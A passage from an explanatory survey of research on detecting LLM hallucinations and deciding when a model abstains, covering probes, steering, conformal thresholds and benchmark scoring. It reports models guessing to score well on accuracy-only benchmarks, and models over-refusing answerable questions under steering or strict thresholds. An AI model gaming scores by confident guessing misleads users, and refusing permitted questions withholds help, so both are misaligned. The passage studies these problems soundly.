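At α = 2, the models declined 97% of unanswerable questions, but also 95% of answerable ones. At α = −2, they declined 19% of unanswerable questions and 2% of answerable ones. The direction affects abstention, but Lavi and colleagues had selected it for that effect. Adding it made the models decline almost regardless of the passage, so the steering results alone are equally consistent with a direction that represents a missing answer and one that makes the models say "unanswerable". The classification results are better evidence that the direction represents a missing answer,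 because those scores come from unmodified hidden states on held-out questions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Questions about people, films or places often fail because the model has learned little about the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x from a large dictionary of directions:

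x ≈ Σ_j a_j d_j + c,

where d_j is a direction, a_j is how active it is, and c is a constant. Training keeps most of the a_j at zero. Each direction, or feature, then often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. They took each feature's smallest difference across the four categories and chose the feature for which this was largest, so that it would work for all four.

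The best features came from the middle layers. The unknown-name feature responded to a misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", while the known-name feature responded to Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen. These titles activated the unknown-name features more often and the known-name features less often.

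Ferrando and colleagues then tested how changing the features affected the model's replies. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chatbot decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one case led the model to invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The researchers also altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, which greatly reduced refusals. They included randomly chosen features for comparison. The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

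Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Some heads normally carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too. The feature therefore appears to affect whether the model retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer.

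The researchers found these features in the base model, which had not been trained to act as a chatbot. Post-training may therefore have connected an existing familiarity signal to replies such as "I don't have that information".

### A default refusal and how it fails

*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Anthropic's related discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to answer by default. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant is enough to activate a group of "can't answer" features. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while familiar names activate "known answer" features that suppress them.

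When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. For Michael Jordan it answered "Basketball". Researchers then changed the features directly:

| Question | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Activate the "known answer" features | The model named a seemingly random sport |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress the "known answer" features | The model sometimes replied with words that suggest doubt, such as "Hypothetical" |
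| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Activate the "unknown name" features | The model did not decline |

The last result doesn't fit the simple account. The other changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so this circuit is probably only part of what controls refusals.

It does help explain one kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, although more weakly than Jordan's. When researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

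The model had apparently treated familiarity with the name as a sign that it could answer this question. That rule works for Jordan's sport, which a model has probably learned if it has learned anything about him, but it fails when a model recognises a person and hasn't learned the fact in question. The forum post also reports familiarity without accuracy. When prompted in Arabic, Gemma 2 2B placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering its entity features still worked.

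### Whether the model "knows that it does not know"

A successful probe may be detecting a property of the hidden states that correlates with the label but has little to do with knowledge. For example, Kossen and colleagues found that their entropy probe for Llama 2 7B did very well on the biomedical questions even when it used early layers. Many of these questions call for "yes" or "no", which limits how much the answers can vary, so a probe could predict low entropy just by recognising the form of the question.

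They also ran a test that is harder to pass this way. They added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, although the probe had never seen passages in training. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell. The questions were the same, so the probe can't have been relying on their topic or wording alone, although the passages also made the prompts longer.

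A signal that detects one reason to abstain may not detect another. Lavi and colleagues applied their directions to questions without passages and reset the threshold for each test. F1 was 71–79% on SelfAware, where the unanswerable questions include subjective ones and ones without a scientific consensus, but only 59–62% on CREPE, a set of questions with false premises. A detector trained on missing information would therefore be a poor choice for questions like the one about Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*.

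A model may also fail to report a signal that affects its behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew each name. The model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature shifted its answers about known names toward "No". The researchers caution that recognising names doesn't imply other forms of self-knowledge and may be specific to how models recall facts.

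A model can also recognise a name and still answer wrongly. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched an earlier Gemma chatbot for features that differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out questions it had declined. The best feature, measured just before the reply, had an AUROC of 0.73. This makes it useful, but many wrong answers would still look safer than some right ones. In ordinary text, the feature responded to phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

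Wrong answers that a model recalls as readily as facts may be the hardest to detect. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Cheang and colleagues whose title says that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If that holds generally, probes would tend to miss well-learned misconceptions, as sampling methods do.

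## Turning a score into a decision to abstain

Detection methods produce a score, but the system has to either answer or abstain. The simplest policy is to answer when the confidence score reaches a threshold and abstain otherwise. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

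p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t > 0.

The system should therefore answer only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so even a wild guess is at least as good as abstaining. This rule is equivalent to Chow's rule with t = 1 − c. Some benchmarks use penalties of this kind.

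Raising the threshold prevents more errors but also withholds more right answers. In the invented example below, a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on 20 and 30% on 20.

| Confidence needed to answer | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72 | 28 | 44 | −12 |
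| 60% | 80% | 66 | 14 | 52 | 24 |
| 80% | 60% | 54 | 6 | 48 | 36 |
| 95% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 36 | 32 |

With a penalty of 3, the best policy answers only questions where confidence is at least 80%, as the rule predicts for t = 0.75. Requiring 95% confidence would prevent four more errors but withhold 16 more right answers. With a penalty of 1, the best policy also answers those at 60%.

The rule works only if p is accurate. A model that gives its answers 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time would pass the 0.75 threshold and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. If the score isn't calibrated, the developer has to choose the threshold by testing it on labelled questions.

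### Conformal abstention

A threshold that keeps errors below 5% on a few labelled questions may have done so by luck. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, allow for this by using conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that give guarantees without assuming a particular distribution of the data. Their procedure has four steps:

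1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers.
2. Let the model answer each one, and record its confidence score and whether the answer is right.
3. For each possible threshold λ, count the wrong answers that score at least λ. Call this number k(λ).
4. Choose the lowest λ for which (k(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable error rate.

With 100 calibration questions and an α of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next question as a wrong answer. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, 1/(n + 1) is above 5%, so the system has to decline every question.

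The procedure guarantees that, on average, the system will give wrong answers to at most α of all questions, including those it declines. If α is 5% and the system answers only 20% of questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test stricter versions that hold with high probability for the particular calibration set. One of them declined every question at α = 5% even with 900 calibration questions, although others needed far fewer.

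The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the next question are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from one unchanging source satisfy this. The assumption fails if a developer calibrates on trivia and users then ask about medicine or about events after the model's training. Replacing the model also requires a new calibration, because the same score may correspond to a different error rate.

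Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the procedure with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. For each question, they sampled ten extra answers and asked the model how many matched its main answer. On questions about people's schedules, which often produced long answers, the system declined 33% of questions at a 5% error limit when the score was the number of matches, and 61% when it was the probability of the whole answer. On trivia, where answers are short, probability did better at a 10% limit, declining 54% of questions compared with 65% for the number of matches.

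Another version compared each of the ten extra answers with the main one and counted the matches. On trivia, with a 10% limit on errors and 800 calibration questions, it declined everything. This implies that for more than 10% of the questions, the main answer was wrong even though all ten extra answers matched it. Conformal abstention can't make such errors detectable, so it enforces the limit by declining more questions.

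The guarantee also depends on correct marking. For the schedule questions, the researchers used the model itself to mark answers and checked 100 of its marks by hand. They estimate that this marking could understate the error rate by up to 5 percentage points, which equals the stricter limit they tested.

### Combining several detectors

A developer may have several scores without knowing which will work best on a new task. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine them with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running several statistical tests at once. They take n calibration questions that the model answers correctly and compute a p-value for each detector:

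q = (1 + number of calibration questions with at least as high a doubt score) / (1 + n).

A small q means that the detector rarely shows this much doubt about questions that the model answers correctly. With K detectors, the system sorts the p-values and flags the question if, for any j, the j-th smallest is at most

(α / H) × (j / K), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. The full formula includes a margin for the limited size of the calibration set. Without that margin, four detectors and an α of 10% give cutoffs of 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.030, 0.032, 0.034 and 0.20 trigger a flag because the third is below its cutoff of 0.036, even though none is below 0.012. Several moderately low p-values can therefore trigger a flag, just as one very low p-value can.

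Li and colleagues tested four open models on trivia and on questions about passages. At a 10% false alarm rate on trivia, the combination caught 82–91% of the questions on which the models tended to hallucinate. The best single score for each model did about as well, but word overlap caught only 30–57%. Combining scores therefore mainly protects against choosing a bad one.

The theory limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many hallucinations the system will catch. In the experiments, Li and colleagues set the cutoffs empirically to reach the 10% false-alarm rate. They also counted a question as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers were acceptable, which probably favours detectors that measure disagreement among answers. All four of their detectors do this, so the combination will still miss errors the model repeats every time.

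Adding a different type of signal may help more. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues combine entropy scores with a probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct. On biomedical questions with the small model Ministral 8B, entropy alone couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system declined to answer almost every question. With the combined scores, the error rate stayed much closer to strict targets. Across four models and three datasets, the combination generally gave the best results, but with semantic entropy on one medical dataset it did not reliably help the system meet its target.

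### Why one threshold is not enough

These combinations all produce a single decision about whether an answer is likely to be wrong. In the July preprint *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) argues that abstention requires separate judgments of whether the model's answer is right and whether the question has an answer.

Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. Most of the models received 150 questions of each kind. Wagner recorded the average log-probability of each answer's tokens and the entropy at the first token, and trained a small classifier on these two numbers. A second classifier, a linear probe, used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The table gives each classifier's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers and for separating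 answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Model | Output confidence: right or wrong | Output confidence: answerable or not | Probe: right or wrong | Probe: answerable or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

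Output confidence was usually a reasonable guide to whether an answer was right but a poor guide to whether the question was answerable. On a standardised scale, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, so it barely separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The probe's answerability scores averaged 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions, so they separated unanswerable questions from the rest but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

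The models got 58–72% of the answerable questions wrong. This probably lowers the AUROC for output confidence, because the models had low confidence on most of the answerable questions too. A more accurate model might score higher on this test without being any better at telling which questions have answers.

The probe could have grouped questions the model got right with those it got wrong because both were labeled "answerable" in training. Wagner trained another probe using only unanswerable questions and questions the model got right. This probe still separated questions the model got wrong from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98, so the grouping doesn't come from the labels alone.

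#### What the probe may be detecting

SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary. To measure how much this matters, Wagner trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a question, not their order. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 without a language model. Most of the probe's performance could therefore come from the questions' wording.

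Another test used ordinary questions about real and invented countries. For Gemma, the probe trained on SelfAware separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.76, although the invented-country questions share no vocabulary with SelfAware's unanswerable ones. This suggests the probe detects something beyond wording. Output confidence separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model was less confident when it encountered the invented names. Low confidence can reveal an unanswerable question when its subject is unfamiliar to the model.

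Questions with false premises are harder to detect because their names and wording are often familiar. Wagner tested 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without, all from CREPE, a set of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models for detecting questions that call for abstention.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
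| Output confidence, with a trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer, a form of P(IK) | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Bag of words | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe's AUROC fell to about 0.7, a more realistic estimate of its performance on such questions. A difference between average hidden states, the type of direction Lavi and colleagues used, did slightly better at 0.74–0.78. Output confidence was close to chance because the models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Asking the models directly whether the premise was false gave an AUROC of 0.64–0.67 on four models and 0.43 on the fifth.

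#### Using the probe to check premises

A model can also be prompted to check a doubtful premise rather than abstain. Wagner tried this on 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 without. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

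Wagner then used the probe to choose the 35% of questions that looked most doubtful and gave the model the challenge prompt only for those. The model now challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the same share of questions was chosen at random. Results with Qwen2.5 7B were similar.

With equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, the reported rates imply that the probe raised the share of challenges aimed at false premises from 56% to 75%, although Wagner says that it roughly tripled their precision. A challenge to a false premise can also contain a wrong correction. An automatic check confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, though it may have rejected some valid ones with unusual wording.

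#### The policy with two thresholds

Wagner's proposed policy answers only if

answerability score ≥ τ_A and confidence score ≥ τ_C.

This allows a separate limit for each type of error. Wagner required the system to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to give at most 50% of the wrong answers the model would otherwise have given. The second limit is lenient, since half the wrong answers could still reach the user.

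To certify these limits, Wagner trained the scores and chose the thresholds on one part of the data, then counted failures on a second part. An exact binomial formula converts each count into an upper bound on the true failure rate. When the system makes no failures on n questions, the bound u satisfies

(1 − u)^n = 0.05.

For n = 41, u is 7%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The table shows the share of correct answers that each policy kept on a third part of the data. An asterisk marks each policy that met both limits.

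| Policy | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen2.5 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 12%* | 38% | 27%* | 31%* | 41% |
| Answerability threshold only | 50% | 12% | 55%* | 44%* | 35%* |
| Both scores combined into one | 88%* | 75% | 73% | 81%* | 47% |
| Two thresholds | 62% | 75% | 100% | 75%* | 47%* |

The two-threshold policy met both limits on only two of the five models. With Llama, it kept far more right answers than the confidence threshold did, but slightly fewer than combining the scores into one number did. Wagner says in the abstract that only the two-threshold policy met both limits on the 14-billion-parameter model, but the detailed results show that the answerability threshold alone did too.

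These percentages come from very few questions. The largest model's 47% and 35% are 8 and 6 right answers out of 17. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each of the four smaller models. The two-threshold policy received a certificate on 68 splits with Llama but on only 18 to 32 with the others. When it received one, it rarely broke the limits on the remaining questions, so the certificates seem reliable, though often hard to obtain.

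Certification was also possible on CREPE, where Wagner used only an answerability threshold and limited the share of false-premise questions answered to 15%. Four of the five models met the limit, but the system then answered only 9–25% of the questions without a false premise.

Wagner, the sole author, ran the experiments on a laptop. The models are small by 2026 standards, the questions are all in English, and the study doesn't test semantic entropy. The certification sets contained only 18 to 23 wrong answers per model, too few to support a strict limit on wrong answers. The results are good evidence that a single confidence score can miss false premises in small models, but much weaker evidence that two thresholds are the best way to combine the signals.

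### Deciding before the model answers

Other work partly supports treating the question separately from the answer. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes a model's missing knowledge from ambiguity in the prompt and says that many methods for estimating uncertainty mix the two. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) estimate uncertainty from the question alone by asking the model whether it can answer accurately and reading the probability it assigns to "Yes" before it writes anything.

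Their method, Internal Confidence, computes this probability from the hidden states at many layers and tokens and takes a weighted average:

IC = Σ_n Σ_l w_{n,l} P(Yes | h_{n,l}),

where h_{n,l} is the hidden state at token n and layer l. The weights w are largest near the last token and the last layer. Unlike the trained version of P(IK) that Kadavath and colleagues used, this needs no training examples. With Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.65 on trivia and 0.61 on science questions. Simply reading "Yes" at the last token and layer gave the same figures after rounding, so averaging didn't improve the ranking there.

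SelfAware gives each question a fixed label, whereas Chen and colleagues call a question answerable if the model gets it right. Their results support estimating uncertainty before the model answers, but they didn't test Wagner's claim that knowledge and answerability need separate scores.

Chen and colleagues also used the early estimate to decide when to search for documents or pass a question to a larger model. They report that this lowered costs without reducing overall performance.

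### Asking the user or searching

Sometimes a clarifying question or a search is more helpful than abstaining. A user who asks for the capital of Georgia may mean the country or the US state, so the system should ask which one. If the answer exists but the model doesn't know it, a search may find it. Neither helps with a question about who won the 2030 World Cup, because the tournament hasn't happened. Low confidence alone doesn't show which of these situations applies.

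Searching when no answer exists can make matters worse. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without a search tool, which could look up Wikipedia pages up to ten times per question. Half of the 1,188 questions were unanswerable because nobody knew the answer, the premise was false or the question lacked necessary context.

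| Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: share answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable: share on which the model abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| – answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| – false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| – missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Search increased correct answers by about 13 percentage points and reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 7 points. Much of that reduction came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 61% to 28%. The other models' average fell by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%. That is a small change given that another language model marked the test and agreed with human markers 84% of the time. The models' low abstention rate on questions with missing context is a larger problem, and it existed even without search.

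The retrieved pages may explain some of the effect. When they contained only material that seemed to support an answer, six of the models abstained on 16–20% of unanswerable questions. When they contained only signs that the question had no answer, the models abstained on 89–99%. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because writers are more likely to discuss why a famous question has no answer. To test the effect of the pages more directly, Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question, each saying that the question was unanswerable. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, possibly because the search tool seldom ranked the new documents highly.

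Changing the prompt worked better. Telling the same six models that abstaining was acceptable raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 60.2%, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4%. The examples also reduced correct answers on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%.

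## How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Xie and colleagues found that models abstain more often when the prompt allows it. But most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, give no credit for abstaining. In their September 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this scoring is one of two reasons models invent answers. The other is pretraining, which they say would lead to false statements even if the training text contained none.

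### How pretraining leads to false answers

The first step of the argument derives, in two parts, a bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The bound is roughly the share of these facts that appear only once in the training text.

The first part connects generating text to classifying it. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as the training text was, and half are false ones drawn at random. A language model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

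err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, err_test is the share of the test it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of training text those statements make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts one only if it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the statement's share of the test. The model can also fail by rejecting valid statements, which happens when their probability is below this cutoff. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff about the same total probability as the training text does. If there are few valid statements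 for every false one, the valid ones below the cutoff can account for little of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. A calibrated model that got 10% of the test wrong would therefore generate false birthdays at least 19.5% of the time.

The second part estimates how many birthdays the model can't classify because they are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates the chance that the next item will be new as roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays it states nowhere else, then about 20% of further birthday questions should concern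 people whose birthdays are missing from the text. The argument doesn't assume that the model forgets anything.

With N training statements, of which a share s appear once, the full bound for birthdays is

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. For a calibrated model and an s of 20%, it gives only 8% when N is a million but 18% when N is 100 million. The simple version is therefore accurate only for very large amounts of text.

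A model can escape the bound by being miscalibrated. For example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore disagree with those who consider hallucination unavoidable, such as Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (*Hallucination is Inevitable*, 2024). The bound applies to models that closely imitate their training text, and post-training can change how closely a model does so.

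Invented references are harder to explain this way. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that several web pages and articles usually mention a published work, so few titles should appear only once. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If so, the share of facts seen once doesn't account for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. They also cite a study by Miao and Kearns that, they say, largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once.

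### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. The second step of the argument is that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guessed at random on 3,650 birthday questions would get about 10 right and outscore a model that declined them all.

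Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common this scoring is. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

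Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their influence, so the survey doesn't show how tests in general treat abstention. One of the four leaderboards belongs to HELM, a much larger collection that includes questions whose correct answer is "I don't know".

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a perfect calibration error of 0, while one that gave only right answers with 0% confidence would have the worst possible error, 100%.

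In a blog post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues show how abstaining can lower a model's score. They compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are derived from the first three.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 24% | 46% |
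| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | −51 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per error would reverse their ranking.

This shows that accuracy can favour the less reliable model, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks cause hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise benchmark scores at every stage, including when they select data and algorithms, but they don't compare models developed under different scoring rules. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half the questions, while most leaderboards still ranked models by accuracy. This is evidence that the pressure to score well isn't overwhelming.

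### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target to each question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error costs 3 points. A target of t uses the familiar penalty of t/(1 − t). (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Tests that penalise errors are much older than language models. The new suggestions are to tell the model the penalty and to add it to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests. A model that is told the penalty can adjust its behaviour and do well under all penalties, whereas without that information a cautious model will do better under some and a bold one under others. Kalai and colleagues call this ability to adjust behavioural calibration. A tester can measure it by comparing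 a model's accuracy and error rates under different penalties, without asking the model to state its confidence.

The 2026 version uses the term "open rubric" for a question that includes its scoring rule. It presents the same incentive as a reward for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t).

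Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple consistency check. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Errors cost 0, rule not stated (ordinary accuracy) | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Errors cost 0, rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
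|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared only about that score would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated, the check raised every model's score, even when errors carried no penalty. But in the no-penalty case, the researchers had told the models never to abstain, so they changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead. The small gains there don't show that abstaining helps accuracy.

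The second column also shows that the check improves scores under a penalty even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the rule mainly helps the model adjust its own behaviour. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated a one-point penalty for errors, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted in the other direction when the prompt told it to make its best guess, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. These adjustments were still too small when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. Without the check, all four models then scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

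Kalai and colleagues also repeated the comparison of o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6%. When the prompt said that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and reached 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained more often, not because it had less knowledge.

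Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an open rubric makes a test less realistic, because users rarely say how confident a chatbot should be before it answers. A model might follow a stated threshold in a test and still guess when an ordinary user asks about a drug dose. Scoring every response as right, wrong or an abstention also leaves no category for a useful guess that the model clearly labels as a guess.

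Penalties may not suit every task either. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announces another benchmark, argues that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. SWE-bench may therefore not need the same penalties as a factual test. An open rubric could set the penalty to zero for such tasks, but the score would then reward guessing, as accuracy does.

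### From unanswerable questions to difficult ones

Researchers built tests of abstention before this debate. Yin, Sun and colleagues created the SelfAware dataset for their 2023 paper *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* It combines 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora with 2,337 answerable questions chosen from existing datasets for their similarity to the unanswerable ones. To detect abstention, a program compared each reply with a list of typical expressions of uncertainty.

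SelfAware's score was F1 for identifying unanswerable questions. GPT-4 scored about 75%, compared with about 85% for human volunteers. Labeling every question unanswerable would have scored 47%. However, many of the unanswerable questions can be identified from their wording alone, as Wagner's bag-of-words classifier later showed.

Known Unknown Questions, also from 2023, by Amayuelas and colleagues, has a similar design. Crowdworkers wrote questions without definite answers, including questions about the future or unsolved problems and questions based on false assumptions. The researchers paired these with answerable questions from other datasets. Fine-tuning on this data made open models considerably better at telling the two kinds apart.

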